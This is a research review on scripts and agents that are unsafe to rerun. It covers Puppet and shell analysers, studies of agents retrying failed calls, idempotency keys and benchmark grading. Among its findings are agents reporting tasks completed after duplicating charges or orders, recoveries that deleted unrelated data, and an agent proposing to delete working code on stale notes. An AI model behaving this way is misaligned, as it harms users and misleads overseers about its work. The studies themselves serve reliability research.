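When a Puppet configuration leaves out a dependency between two resources, such as a package and a service, a run may still succeed because Puppet happens to apply them in an order that works. *Detecting Missing Dependencies and Notifiers in Puppet Programs* describes a tool that can find the missing dependency even from a successful run.

The tool groups system calls by resource, using the messages Puppet prints when it starts and finishes each resource. It marks every path as produced or consumed by a resource. If one resource produces a file that another consumes, and the configuration doesn't set their order, the tool reports the pair.

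The documentation for the tool, FSMoVe, shows such a report for a download step that creates `/tmp/al-agent` and a package installation that reads it. The report also gives the trace line (54333) where the download step opened the file.

To make these connections, the tool has to track more than reads and writes. For example, Puppet writes the settings file for a time-synchronisation service under a temporary name and then renames it. A tracer that ignored the rename could not link the final file to the resource that produced it.

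The researchers ran the tool on 351 Puppet modules and found 57 previously unknown faults in 30 of them. Of these, 43 were missing dependencies and 14 were failures to restart a service after its configuration changed. They reproduced every fault by hand, and developers accepted fixes for 16 of the 21 projects that received them. The later published version of the work, *Practical Fault Detection in Puppet Programs* (Sotiropoulos, Mitropoulos and Spinellis, 2020), reports 92 previously unknown issues in 33 modules.

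The tool can raise a false alarm when two resources use the same file but work in either order. It also needs Puppet's list of dependencies to compare with the trace, and a shell script provides only the order of its commands.

### Checking a configuration without running it

Rehearsal, a static analysis tool that Shambaugh and colleagues built for Puppet, translates each resource into a small program of operations such as creating a directory, writing a file, copying and deleting. In this model, a file system is a map from paths to contents, and each program takes a file system and returns either a new one or an error. Rehearsal looks up the files that a package installs and models the installation as creating all of them.

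Rehearsal first checks whether every allowed order of the programs gives the same result. It translates the programs into logical formulas, and a constraint solver searches for a starting file system from which two orders give different results. If the solver proves that none exists, the configuration is deterministic.

This could require a huge number of comparisons, because *n* resources with no stated dependencies have *n*! possible orders. Rehearsal avoids most of them by finding resources that it can swap without changing the result. It also ignores files that only one resource touches. The Git package, for example, has more than 500 files, but in most configurations that install it, no other resource uses them.

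Once Rehearsal has shown that the order makes no difference, it can choose any allowed order and treat the whole configuration as one program, *e*. It then checks idempotence by asking the solver whether

*e* ≡ *e*; *e*

holds, which means that running *e* once gives the same result as running it twice from every starting file system. In the earlier example of copying a file and then deleting the original, the solver can choose a start in which the original exists. One run succeeds, but two runs end in an error, so the configuration isn't idempotent.

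Shambaugh and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which a configuration removes Perl and then installs the Go compiler. On the version of Ubuntu they used, Go needs Perl. If both are present, removing Perl also removes Go, but Puppet has already recorded Go as installed and doesn't reinstall it. The next run installs Go, which brings Perl back, so later runs keep alternating between removing both and installing both.

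Shambaugh and colleagues tested Rehearsal on 13 configurations from public sources. They had confirmed by hand that six contained ordering faults, one of which nobody had reported before. With all its shortcuts, Rehearsal checked the order of each configuration in less than two seconds. Without the test for swappable resources, four of the checks were still running after ten minutes. The idempotence check took less than a second in every case. An earlier prototype that ran different orders in containers took several hours for configurations with fewer than ten resources.

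These results come from a favourable sample, because the researchers chose only configurations without embedded shell commands, which Rehearsal cannot analyse. Rehearsal also misses files that a package's installation script creates, and each of its results applies to only one operating system.

Like the definition of idempotence used by Hanappi and colleagues, the idempotence check can accept a configuration that fails on the first run and passes on the second. If `e` fails from a clean start, the sequence `e; e` fails too, and the solver treats the results as equal. Rehearsal can still catch a missing dependency with the order check, because one order fails and another succeeds. But if the configuration requires the wrong order, every allowed order fails in the same way, and neither check finds a difference. A suitable check would test whether `e` succeeds from the clean start, which the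 formulas could express.

### Checking pairs of resources

Hanappi and colleagues reduced the number of orders in another way. In their model, a state satisfies a resource if applying the resource succeeds and changes nothing. A resource *b* preserves a resource *a* if every state that satisfies *a* still satisfies it after *b* runs, even if *b* fails.

In the integer example from the first section, step two doesn't preserve step one. The state −1 satisfies step one, but step two turns it into 1, which step one would change to 0.

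Hanappi and colleagues proved that a configuration converges if every resource is idempotent and preserves all the others except those that must come after it. After the first resource succeeds, the state satisfies it, because the resource is idempotent. Each later resource adds its own result without undoing the earlier ones, so a successful run ends in a state that satisfies every resource. On the next run, each resource succeeds without changing anything, whatever order Puppet chooses.

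Convergence can be shown by checking pairs of resources instead of every possible order. Ten resources with no dependencies have 3,628,800 possible orders but only 90 ordered pairs. A configuration can fail this check and still converge, although Hanappi and colleagues expect that to be rare.

In a simplified script for installing the GlassFish application server, one resource downloads an archive unless GlassFish is already installed. Another deletes the archive after it has been unpacked, which undoes the download. If the installation fails, each later run can download the archive and delete it again. One solution is to delete the archive only after GlassFish is installed.

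Unlike Rehearsal, the researchers' tool runs the resources in containers and records the changes. Its tests cover only the states it reaches from a clean machine, while Rehearsal's proof covers every state. A pair of resources could therefore pass the tests and still conflict in an untested state. However, running the resources lets the tool handle shell commands inside a Puppet configuration.

The researchers used the tool to test 101 public modules and 11 scripts with known faults, which took 9.15 days of running time. It found all the known faults and five new ones, including one in a module that downloaded the same program on every run.

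A configuration that fails at first and passes on a later run can also satisfy their definition of convergence, but the tests can still expose one common cause, an undeclared dependency. When the configuration states no dependency between two resources, the tests run them in both orders. If one resource needs a file from the other, it fails when it runs first.

### Shell and Python scripts

A Puppet resource usually names the item it manages and describes its intended final state, but a command in a shell script may act on a path that the script works out while running. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, gives the example of an old fault in the updater for Steam, a video game service. One line stored the path of the updater's folder in a variable. If that line failed, the variable was empty, and a command hundreds of lines later deleted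 every file the user had permission to delete.

To find such a fault, an analyser has to follow the variable through the script and know what each command does. Most commands are separate programs whose effects depend on their options, and almost any of them can fail. Each possible failure creates another path through the script.

Python scripts cause similar difficulties. A file name may come from a user or a library, and the script can load other code or start other programs. Rehearsal's small language avoids these problems because it has no variables or loops and uses a fixed set of paths. But administrators also configure servers with general programming languages, and Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025) found in *A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code* that idempotency faults in such programs were infrequent but persistent.

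Lazarek and colleagues built SaSh, an analyser for shell scripts. It follows a script's commands, using placeholders for unknown values and a rule for each common command. The rule for `cat`, which prints a file, requires the file to exist, and the rule for `rm` marks a file as deleted. SaSh can therefore report that `rm a.txt; cat a.txt` will fail.

The researchers tested SaSh on 61 real scripts with 116 documented faults. It found 115 of them within 60 seconds per script and raised no false alarms about the same faults in the corrected versions. ShellCheck, a widely used tool that looks for suspicious patterns in a script's text, gave a relevant warning for 42 of the faults. The comparison favours SaSh somewhat, because the researchers chose its fault categories after reviewing these scripts. SaSh also found 70 new faults in 44 other projects, which is more independent evidence of its usefulness.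 Developers had accepted 27 fixes by the time of writing.

SaSh will probably still miss the fault in the word-count script. To avoid warning about nearly every command, it assumes a favourable starting environment. Nothing in the script deletes `cache/words.txt` before `wc` reads it, so SaSh can assume the file already exists.

SaSh could begin with a model of the clean start and mark every other path as missing. The `wc` command would then break its own rule. SaSh still wouldn't detect the missing folder in `total.sh`, because it treats each path separately and doesn't record that `out/total.txt` must be inside an existing folder. Analysing two copies of a script in a row could find pass-then-fail scripts. With `mv X Y`, the first copy would remove `X` and the second would need it. Lazarek and colleagues did not test these changes.

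Static analysis also depends on accurate rules describing what each command does. Lazarek and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, and SaSh treats a command without a rule as having no effects. *Caruca* (2025) describes a way to produce rules automatically by running commands, tracing their system calls and comparing the files before and after. Tracing individual commands could therefore help static analysis cover more scripts.

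A language model could review a script without a written rule for every command, since its training included many examples of what commands do. But the models in Cuadron and Gupta's study were poor at judging finished work. That study covered errors of every kind, so it doesn't show how well a model would detect a script that reads a file before creating it.

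## When running again does damage, and how to make reruns safe

Rerunning a script repeats whatever the failed run had already done. Suppose a script orders supplies and then fails because the folder for the receipt doesn't exist. If an agent creates the folder and runs the script again, the script exits with code 0, but the supplies are delivered twice. Restoring the container before the rerun wouldn't prevent this, because the supplier's records are outside the container and still include the first order.

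### Harm after a partial run

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, measured how often agents do such damage when their own code fails. They used recorded runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps where agents write blocks of Python that change the apps' databases. For example, a block that adds an item to a cart, saves an address and places an order may fail at the third step, after the first two have taken effect. The agent sees the error, rewrites the block and runs it again. In 13,988 runs, 1,897 blocks failed after at least one call that could change data. In 70.6% of those cases, the agent issued the same calls again.

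Repeating a call isn't always harmful, so Trofimov and Novikov replayed 200 such failures, drawn from the runs of ten models. They compared the databases before the failed block, after it and at the end of the run. They counted a recovery as harmful if it made a change the task didn't allow. They confirmed that the failed block had changed something in 145 cases. Of the 143 whose outcome they could determine, 30 led to a harmful recovery, and in all 30 the damage was still there when the run ended. After weighting for how they drew the sample, they estimate the rate at 24.6%, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%.

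Of the 30 harmful recoveries for which the databases had confirmed a partial change, 20 duplicated an effect, four deleted data unrelated to the task, and six made a new change that was wrong, such as ordering the wrong product. One safeguard is to watch for repeated calls. Across all 51 harmful recoveries in the sample, including the 21 without a confirmed partial change, a rule that did this found 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all harm, because a first deletion or a first wrong order does not repeat an earlier call.

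The estimate may not hold for other apps or newer models. The shopping app accounts for 136 of the 145 confirmed cases, and only nine of the 200 episodes came from models released in 2026. A wrong order can also be a planning mistake that the agent would have made even if nothing had failed. But these agents usually rewrote their code, so they could leave out the steps that had already worked, which someone rerunning an unchanged script can't do.

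### When nobody knows whether a request worked

The AppWorld agents could have looked up what the failed block had done, but that isn't always enough. If a request to charge a customer times out, either the request or the reply may have been lost. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that assuming the request succeeded can leave the work undone, while assuming it failed can lead to repeating an irreversible action.

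*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested what agents do in this situation. The study used LIMBO, a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. LIMBO introduces twelve kinds of fault and records every change that takes effect. Nine models were given tasks such as billing several customers and told to do everything exactly once. Some of the 25,930 runs used existing harnesses, such as GitHub Copilot CLI and Codex CLI, instead of a minimal one.

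Li wanted to know whether avoiding duplicates depends mainly on the model, the harness or the tool contract. The contract is what a service offers its users, such as a way to look up past requests or protection against repeated ones. The answer depends on whether an immediate check can reveal what happened:

| Factor | A check reveals the outcome | A check doesn't reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% |
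| Tool contract | 30% | 81% |
| Kind of fault | 18% | 10% |

These are shares of only the variation in duplicates that the statistical analysis could explain. In a separate experiment that also varied the harness, the harness's shares were 3% and 0%.

When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the request in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked before trying again. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. When the original request was delayed, the strongest models duplicated it in 56% of runs, because the original arrived after they had checked, found nothing and sent it again. When the network delivered a request twice without reporting any error, the figure was 74%.

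Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of delayed requests. Until a delayed request arrives, the agent can't distinguish it from one that is lost for good. An agent that always completes the task when a request is lost must send it again at some point. If the request was only delayed and arrives after that, the service carries out both.

Waiting before checking works if there is a known limit on the delay. When every delay was 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave exactly the right effects in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait did so in only 84%.

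An idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request, avoids the wait. The service carries out at most one request per key and answers any repeat with the original result, so a delayed request and its repeat can't both take effect if they have the same key. When Li let every service accept keys, agents attached them in 98% of the runs with faults, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

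Automatic retries, by contrast, lowered the share of runs with exactly the right effects from 72% to 50%. The software around the model resent failed requests up to three times without telling the model. Agents' final reports gave little warning, since they described the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which the agents had duplicated something.

### A faulty script, rewritten

The next script uses `place-order`, an imaginary program that sends a list of items to a supplier and prints a receipt. The file `items.txt` comes with the task.

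```sh
#!/bin/sh
[ -f done ] && exit 0
touch done
sort items.txt > out/order.txt
mkdir -p out
place-order out/order.txt
```

From a clean start, the shell can't write the sorted list because the folder `out` doesn't exist. `place-order` then finds no list, and the script exits with an error. The second run finds `done` and exits with 0, although no order has been placed. Removing the two lines about `done` would let the second run place the order, but every later run would place another.

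Here is a version that is safe to rerun:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
set -e
id=$1
mkdir -p out
[ -f "out/$id.receipt" ] && exit 0
sort items.txt > "out/$id.tmp"
mv "out/$id.tmp" "out/$id.txt"
place-order --key "order-$id" "out/$id.txt" > "out/$id.tmp"
mv "out/$id.tmp" "out/$id.receipt"
```

The user now supplies an order number, for example with `sh order.sh 417`. A retry uses the same number, and a new order gets a new one. Suppose that on the first run the supplier accepts the order, but the connection drops before the receipt arrives:

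| Step | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Create `out` | creates it | finds it already there |
| Look for a receipt | finds none | finds none |
| Write the sorted list | writes it | writes the same list again |
| Place the order | the supplier accepts it, but the connection drops | the supplier recognises the key and returns the original receipt |
| Save the receipt | doesn't get this far | saves it |
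| Exit code | an error | 0 |
| Orders at the supplier | 1 | 1 |

A third run would find the receipt and stop. The script fails on the first run and passes on the second, but it doesn't depend on leftover state. With a working connection, it succeeds on the first run from a clean start.

The rewrite applies six remedies, each of which removes a different failure:

| Remedy | Failure it removes |
|---|---|
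| Put each step after the steps it needs | steps in reverse order, which work only on a later run |
| Create everything the script uses, unless the instructions supply it | a script like `total.sh`, which works only where the agent made the folder |
| Check for the desired result, not for a trace of an earlier attempt | skipping the work because a marker exists when the result doesn't |
| Write to a temporary file, then rename it | mistaking a half-written file for a finished one |
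| Record completion last | a marker that survives a crash although the work never finished |
| Give each external operation its own key | a second order, charge or message |

A script that writes its completion marker last still needs to check for the result itself. If someone later deletes the result but leaves the marker, a script that checks only the marker will never replace the result.

Renaming works because it happens in a single step within one disk volume. *Make the work idempotent* explains that other programs then find either no file or the complete one. The temporary file should be in the same folder as the final one, because moving a file to another disk means copying it, and a copy can stop halfway.

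An error handler that deletes unfinished work gives weaker protection, because a killed process never reaches its handler. *Safe by Accident* (2026) describes crash tests of model-written code in which a reference solution undoes its work after an error but not when the process is killed.

According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, calculations that take little computing and always give the same result can simply run again, so the script keeps no record of whether it has sorted the list. The order needs a key, though. If someone deletes the `out` folder, the next run sends order 417 again, but the supplier still recognises the repeat if it has kept the key.

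One problem remains if `items.txt` changes between the two runs, because the same key would then come with a different list. LIMBO's billing service, which follows the rules of the payment company Stripe, rejects such a request. This is safer than returning the old receipt, which would make it look as if the supplier had accepted the new list.

These remedies cover only what is in the script. If an agent fixes something outside the script during a session, it also has to add that fix to the script, as Li and colleagues arranged in HerAgent.

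### Keeping the key when the code changes

A script with a fixed order number sends the same key every time it runs unchanged, but an agent that rewrites the code may change the key. In a small pilot, Trofimov and Novikov replayed 17 failures and had a local model, gpt-oss-20b, label each operation as it continued. Six of the 17 recoveries were harmful without labels, five with labels that blocked repeats, and seven when the harness also rejected every change without a label. The model tended to give repeated operations new labels, so the system treated them as new work.

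The pilot used one model and one prompt, so it can't show how common this is. The researchers also cite an experiment called Rubicon, in which agents changed the key in 29 of 66 recoveries. In LIMBO, agents that resent a delayed request reused the original key 432 times and created a new one twice. None of the repeats with the original key caused a duplicate. The models differed, but the tasks may also have affected the results. LIMBO's agents repeated a single call whose key they could still see, while the AppWorld agents rewrote whole blocks of code.

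A harness could instead calculate the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key that combines the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time period. Identical requests within the same period get the same key. But a retry just after the period ends gets a new key, and an intended second order may be mistaken for a retry.

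Trofimov and Novikov checked what would have happened if a harness had blocked calls with the same content as an earlier successful one. Depending on how strictly it compared them, the harness would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. In 30 episodes, it would also have matched changes that the task required. After emptying a cart, for example, an agent may need to put the same product back.

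If a model rewrites a script after the fourth paid call to generate an image fails, running the new version could mean paying for the first three images again. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (Jiang, Pan and Wu, 2026) describes a system that records each completed call under its position in the code, its branch if several calls run in parallel, and the number of times that position has already run. When the rewritten script reaches a recorded call, the system returns the stored result.

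The system rejects the new version before it starts if it removes or alters a completed call. Without this check, a script that requests a changed image could silently receive the old one. In tests on media tasks, 22 accepted repairs reused 258 recorded calls without a duplicate. In a live test with six parallel calls, seven calls were billed in total instead of twelve.

This approach also rejects some harmless edits. If the model moves a completed call into a helper function, the call has a new position and looks like new work. Jiang and colleagues prove that no local label of this kind can recognise every moved call without sometimes confusing two different ones. They chose to stop such a rewrite before it spends any money.

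### Automatic repair

Language models can also repair code that already fails on a second run. *NIODebugger* (Ke, 2025) describes a tool that does this for Java tests that pass at first and then fail when rerun. The tool runs each test several times in one process and records how the error changes. The model then chooses which parts of the project's source code to read and writes a fix. If the fix doesn't work, the model can try up to three more times, using the results of the previous attempt.

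Changes in the error from one run to the next can show what has accumulated. In a test from Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, the average response time should be 100, but it is 133.33 on the second run, then 125, then 120, because measurements from earlier runs are still in memory. GPT-4 first wrote a wrong fix, based on the assumption that each new measurement added 100, but wrote one that the developers accepted when it was given the errors from repeated runs.

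The tool repaired 101 of 172 tests (58.7%) from 20 projects using GPT-4. It repaired 89 and 103 in two repeats of the experiment. A repair counted only if the test survived 50 reruns, no other test broke, and an experienced developer agreed that the test still checked the same thing. ODRepair, an older tool that doesn't use a language model, repaired 59.

Removing either kind of information reduced the number of tests the tool repaired, to 42 when the model couldn't request source code and to 55 when it didn't see the errors from repeated runs. With neither, the tool repaired 26. By publication, developers had merged 58 of the 101 fixes and rejected one, and 42 were pending. The rejected fix was correct, but the developer didn't consider the leftover state harmful.

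GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models would probably repair more tests. But every test in the study passed on its first run, and the usual repair was to clean up what the test left behind. A script that fails and then passes needs to create the missing item before using it instead. Ke's tool wouldn't select such a script for repair, because it only selects tests that pass first and then fail.

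### Asking for code that is safe to rerun

An instruction to avoid duplicates helps some models. Li removed the instruction to do everything exactly once from the tasks of six models. For faults that a check could resolve, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22%. Most of that increase came from the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%, while the stronger models' rate rose from 4% to 7%. For delayed requests, the overall rate rose from 58% to 71%.

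Longer advice added little for strong models. Li gave four models five more sentences of advice about checking before a retry and reusing keys, which can't help with keys where the service doesn't accept them. The weakest model, mai-code-1.1-flash, produced exactly the right effects in 67% of runs, up from 59%. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 77%, and GPT-6 Sol went from 79% to 78%.

Those agents had just seen a request fail, but the author of a script has to think of reruns before anything goes wrong. An instruction might therefore matter more for scripts, though this is inferred from tests of single calls. The 24 tasks in *Safe by Accident* never mention crashes. On the task of adding a comment to a database, 12% of the working programs were unsafe after a crash. Another 76% were safe only by accident, so a later edit could easily remove the protection.

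A grader has to run a script again to find out whether an instruction to make it safe to rerun has worked. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a task that asks for an idempotent script to correct the settings of several services. The grader only searches each settings file for text such as `LISTEN_PORT=9001`, so a script that added the line again on every run would pass.

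*NetAgentBench* applies an agent's network configuration a second time, and this check makes up a third of the score. It examines only the state afterwards, so in the benchmark's example, where a router may briefly lose its neighbour, the configuration would still pass if the connection had recovered by then. LIMBO is stricter. It records effects, so a double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

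## How often agents make this error, compared with people

No study appears to have measured how often agents write scripts that fail on the first run and pass on the second, whether in shell, Ansible, or Terraform (a tool that creates servers and other cloud resources from a written description). To measure this, a researcher would run scripts that agents had delivered twice in a row from a clean start and count those that failed and then passed. The figures below are therefore indirect evidence.

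*NetAgentBench* comes closest because it replays every configuration command from an agent's session, in order, on the network as the session left it. An agent earns the robustness part of the score only if the network meets all the requirements both before and after this replay. An agent whose network falls short before the replay therefore gets zero for robustness, even if the replay would have repaired it. The benchmark also can't reveal a forgotten step like the one in `total.sh`, because the replay includes every configuration command the agent typed.

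The published results don't show how often a successful configuration broke on replay. GPT-5, the best of the four models, succeeded in 24.0% of its 75 runs and had an average score of 0.508. That score is the mean of the share of requirements met, robustness, and the share of valid commands. GPT-5 could have scored 0.508 whether all of its successful configurations survived the replay or none did.

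There is also a single recorded case in which an agent may have done harm by rerunning its own script. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an agent that had a working script and had checked its output, then invalidated that output by rerunning or rewriting the script to tidy up. The revised harness stops agents from rerunning such a script after a successful final check. This protects the output but removes a chance to discover that a script works only once.

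### One run on a clean machine

*AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* has the most relevant figures on first runs. The researchers gave the same 100 prompts to Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Each prompt asked for a project that was fully reproducible in a clean environment, with complete code, a complete list of packages and their versions, and brief instructions. Between projects, the researchers reset the test machine to the same 91 packages, so nothing one project installed could help the next.

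Of the 300 projects, 205 ran without any changes:

| Agent | Python | JavaScript | Java | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 32 of 40 | 21 of 35 | 20 of 25 | 73 of 100 |
| Gemini | 40 of 40 | 25 of 35 | 7 of 25 | 72 of 100 |
| Codex | 35 of 40 | 19 of 35 | 6 of 25 | 60 of 100 |
| All | 107 of 120 (89.2%) | 65 of 105 (61.9%) | 33 of 75 (44.0%) | 205 of 300 (68.3%) |

The researchers attribute much of the difference between languages to how each declares packages. Python uses a simple list, while a Java project needs a more complicated file with nested settings.

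Missing packages, the most familiar example of something that exists only on the author's machine, caused only 10 of the 95 failures. Bugs in the code caused 50, 16 projects were too malformed to run, 15 had other problems such as conflicting package versions, and four conflicted with the operating system. The tables list 13 projects that left out at least one package, or 4.3% of the total, although the text gives the share as 13%. Some of these projects could still run, for example because another package had installed the missing one.

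A single clean run can't show which of the 95 failed projects would have worked on a second run. The researchers retried failed projects only after installing a missing package or correcting the code.

A second run can't help the 16 malformed projects, which leaves a rough upper limit of 79 of the 300 (26%) that could fail and then pass. The real number is probably far lower, because rerunning a program doesn't normally install a missing package or correct a faulty line. The most likely candidates are among the code bugs, which included wrong assumptions about file locations and mistakes in waiting for slow operations to finish. The 205 successes could also include projects that work only once.

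The study tested Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Codex version 0.52.0. Newer models have since replaced them, so the failure rates are probably too high for current agents. The study didn't measure how often the older agents wrote fail-then-pass scripts, so it gives no baseline for estimating how much less often current agents write them.

### Tests that models add to existing ones

Research on flaky tests allows a comparison between models and people on the same software. Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, gave GPT-4o and Mistral Large existing test files from four database systems and asked for additional tests. They ran each test 30 times and counted it as flaky if it both passed and failed. With the two models combined, the results were:

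| Database system | Flaky existing tests | Flaky generated tests, among those that passed |
|---|---|---|
| SAP HANA | 13 of 19,947 (0.07%) | 11 of 3,451 (0.32%) |
| MySQL | 13 of 2,127 (0.61%) | 5 of 1,110 (0.45%) |
| DuckDB | 0 of 236,185 | 89 of 158,385 (0.06%) |
| SQLite | 0 of 388,282 | 10 of 179,050 (0.01%) |

The models' tests were flaky more often in three of the four systems, but mostly for reasons unrelated to leftover state. Of the 115 flaky generated tests, 72, all for DuckDB, relied on the database returning rows in a particular order that the query didn't specify.

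Only 12 of the 115 were non-idempotent-outcome tests, which interfere with their own later runs. Nine of these were for a single SAP HANA file. In that file, both models used an existing function that increases a counter and never resets it, and the existing tests that used the function had the same fault.

All 13 of the flaky existing tests for MySQL were non-idempotent-outcome tests. One counted events in variables that kept their values from the previous run. Nine of the models' 12 cases were for SAP HANA, so at most three were for MySQL. That is at most 0.27% of the generated MySQL tests, compared with 0.61% of the existing ones. The numbers are small, and the 13 existing tests came from only four files, but they are no evidence that models made this error more often than people did.

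These counts don't show how many tests failed on the first run and passed later. The researchers' definition of flaky would include such tests, but they sorted the tests by cause, not by the order of outcomes.

Berndt and colleagues also tested how readily the models copy a fault. They added a check that fails at random half the time to the existing tests for SAP HANA and MySQL, then asked the models for new tests again. GPT-4o copied the check into 69% of its new tests for SAP HANA and 42% of those for MySQL. Mistral Large copied it into 78% and 58%. A model usually copied the check into every new test in a file or into none of them.

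The researchers suspect that the models copied more from SAP HANA because its source code is private and was not in their training data, so they relied more on the examples in the prompt. Both models are now old, and they wrote these tests in response to a single prompt, without running anything. An agent that runs its tests repeatedly might notice a check that fails half the time.

### Reports of agent failures

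Users' complaints are another possible source of evidence. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) searched 16,586 reports about AI coding tools on the code-sharing site GitHub and confirmed 547 safety failures. It also reviewed 185 research papers and sorted the failures from both sources into 33 types.

One type, "Brittle Configuration", covers scripts that depend on fixed assumptions about one environment and fail when deployed elsewhere. It appears in three of the papers but in none of the 547 incidents.

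This zero is weak evidence that the problem is rare. Before counting, Al Hasan and Biswas removed setup errors and ordinary bugs that caused no operational harm, and many scripts that fail on another machine would fall into one of those groups. Someone who finds that a script needs a missing folder may also just create it without reporting the problem. The researchers warn that public reports over-represent severe, visible failures, and that their data can't show how often agents fail per task.

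### Benchmarks of infrastructure code

Several recent benchmarks for code that sets up servers do not test a second run, even though administrators routinely reapply such code.

IaC-Eval, a Terraform benchmark, compares the resources in the generated code with what the user asked for. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) found that only 59% of the benchmark's reference solutions completed Terraform's plan stage, which works out the necessary changes without making them. A second deployment of the other 41% could not have been tested. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026) uses unit tests to check that the code defines the right resources, permissions and connections.

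*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) describes a system that checks a template's format and syntax, deploys it on Amazon's cloud service, and sends any error back to the model, which then revises the template. Because the template changes between attempts, a later success doesn't show what would happen if someone deployed the same template twice.

*Large Language Models for IT Automation Tasks* (Hassan, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 126 Ansible tasks based on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. The benchmark runs each script once in a fresh container with a prepared starting state, checks the result and resets the container.

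None of these checks deploys the same code twice. Adding a second run should be easy, at least for Ansible, because Molecule already does one.

### Why the rates can't be compared

Here are some of the figures for agents beside those for people:

| Source | Who wrote the code | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* | agents | projects that failed on a clean first run | 95 of 300 (31.7%) |
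| Bouzenia and Pradel | agents | benchmark cases that failed at least one replay | 108 of 198 (55%) |
| Hummer and colleagues | people | versions of setup packages with a task that was not idempotent | 92 of 298 (31%) |
| Wei and colleagues | people | Java tests that passed and then failed | 223 of 40,019 (0.6%) |

The similar figures for agents (31.7%) and people (31%) measure nearly opposite problems. The first is the share of agents' projects that failed on the first run, and nobody tried a second. The 31% covers people's packages containing tasks that failed or made further changes when someone ran them again.

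The reported rate also depends on whether researchers counted tests or whole projects. If each test had an independent 0.6% chance of failing on a second run, a project with 100 tests would have a 45% chance of containing at least one that fails. A rate per test will therefore look much lower than a rate per project, even if the code was written with equal care.

People had also had more chance to find and remove faults in their code, since administrators had already published the setup packages and MySQL's developers maintain their tests. The researchers measured the agents' projects on delivery. This difference makes people look better than their first drafts would. But Wei and colleagues chose projects that already had known flaky tests, which probably makes people look worse.

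### A mistake learned from people

Agents may make this error because their models learned it from code in the training data. People make it too, as the missing dependencies in Puppet modules show. Published scripts rarely come with a record of the commands their authors ran beforehand, so a model trained on them would see many scripts that rely on a folder or package without seeing the command that created or installed it. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* makes a similar suggestion about packages but doesn't test it.

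In the copying experiment by Berndt and colleagues, models reproduced a fault that was in the prompt, not the training data. They did so more often for the system whose code they had not seen in training. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that an agent working in a project with this error is likely to repeat it.

In the database study, the mistakes in the generated tests had different causes from those in the existing tests. The most common fault in the generated tests, relying on the order of rows, was absent from the existing DuckDB tests. This is some evidence that models don't simply repeat people's mistakes, but it isn't decisive, because developers may once have made the same mistake and corrected it.

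### A session that keeps its state

A second explanation, which has the most direct evidence, is that the error occurs because the container persists between runs. A repair made by hand stays in the container, so the script can pass even if it doesn't include that repair. Bouzenia and Pradel traced nearly half of their failed replays to builds that relied on state left in the agent's container. Far fewer of HerAgent's setups worked on clean replay when HerAgent didn't write repairs back into its scripts.

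Some designers already treat leftover state as a hazard. *NetAgent* (2026) describes a system for analysing network traffic that runs each step in a fresh sandbox, then destroys the sandbox. The system keeps only the results it explicitly records, so failed steps leave no partial state behind. A folder that an agent made by hand for `total.sh` would be gone by the next step, as with HerAgent's restored checkpoints.

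However, a lasting session doesn't explain every case. It can explain why a script lacks a command that the agent typed by hand, but not why the steps of the word-count script are in the wrong order. The agent has to write them in that order first, and the session then makes the mistake easier to miss. The missing packages in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* may not come from a session either, because the paper describes current models as generating code once. It recommends that they test the code in clean environments instead.

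This explanation applies to people as well as language models, because both work on machines where files and packages accumulate. If this buildup is the main cause, programmers who test their scripts only on their own computers should make the same error.

### State the model can't see

The third explanation is that models are poor at working out what is on a machine they can't see. A model writing a script has to keep track of which files and packages will exist at each step on someone else's machine.

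Hassan and colleagues offer some support. They tested 14 models on their Ansible tasks, and even the best produced a correct script within ten attempts only 12.0% of the time. They examined 1,411 failures and attributed 44.87% to poor reasoning about "state reconciliation", comparing a machine's current state with the desired one and making only the necessary changes.

That label, however, combines errors with variables (11.43%), host names (11.84%), file paths (11.63%) and templates (9.97%). In one of the researchers' examples, a script compares an operating system's version, stored as text, with the number 7. The comparison fails, so a variable never receives a value, and a later step that needs the variable fails too. The model treated text as a number, which is a different error from failing to account for what an earlier step had left on the machine. Path errors are closer to the problem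 this report covers, but a wrong path can also be a simple typo.

Warning the models about common errors helped only a little, raising the best model's success rate within ten attempts from 12.0% to 15.5%. Hassan and colleagues take this as a sign of deeper limits in the models' reasoning. All 14 models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and are now old, so the result is weak evidence about the models behind current coding agents.

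Al Hasan and Biswas found 105 incidents, 19.2% of their total, in which an agent lost track of the real state of a system. In one, an agent relied on eight-day-old notes without checking the current production code, wrongly concluded that the login process was broken, and proposed deleting working code. The agent could have read the current files, so it failed to check rather than failing to reason about something hidden. In Li's tests of repeated requests, the strongest models nearly always checked when a check could reveal what had happened.

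Agents may now forget the state of a project or the user's earlier instructions less often. Reports of this fell from 22 in September 2025 to five in January 2026. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models able to handle longer sessions may be the reason, but they couldn't confirm it because many reports omit the model version.

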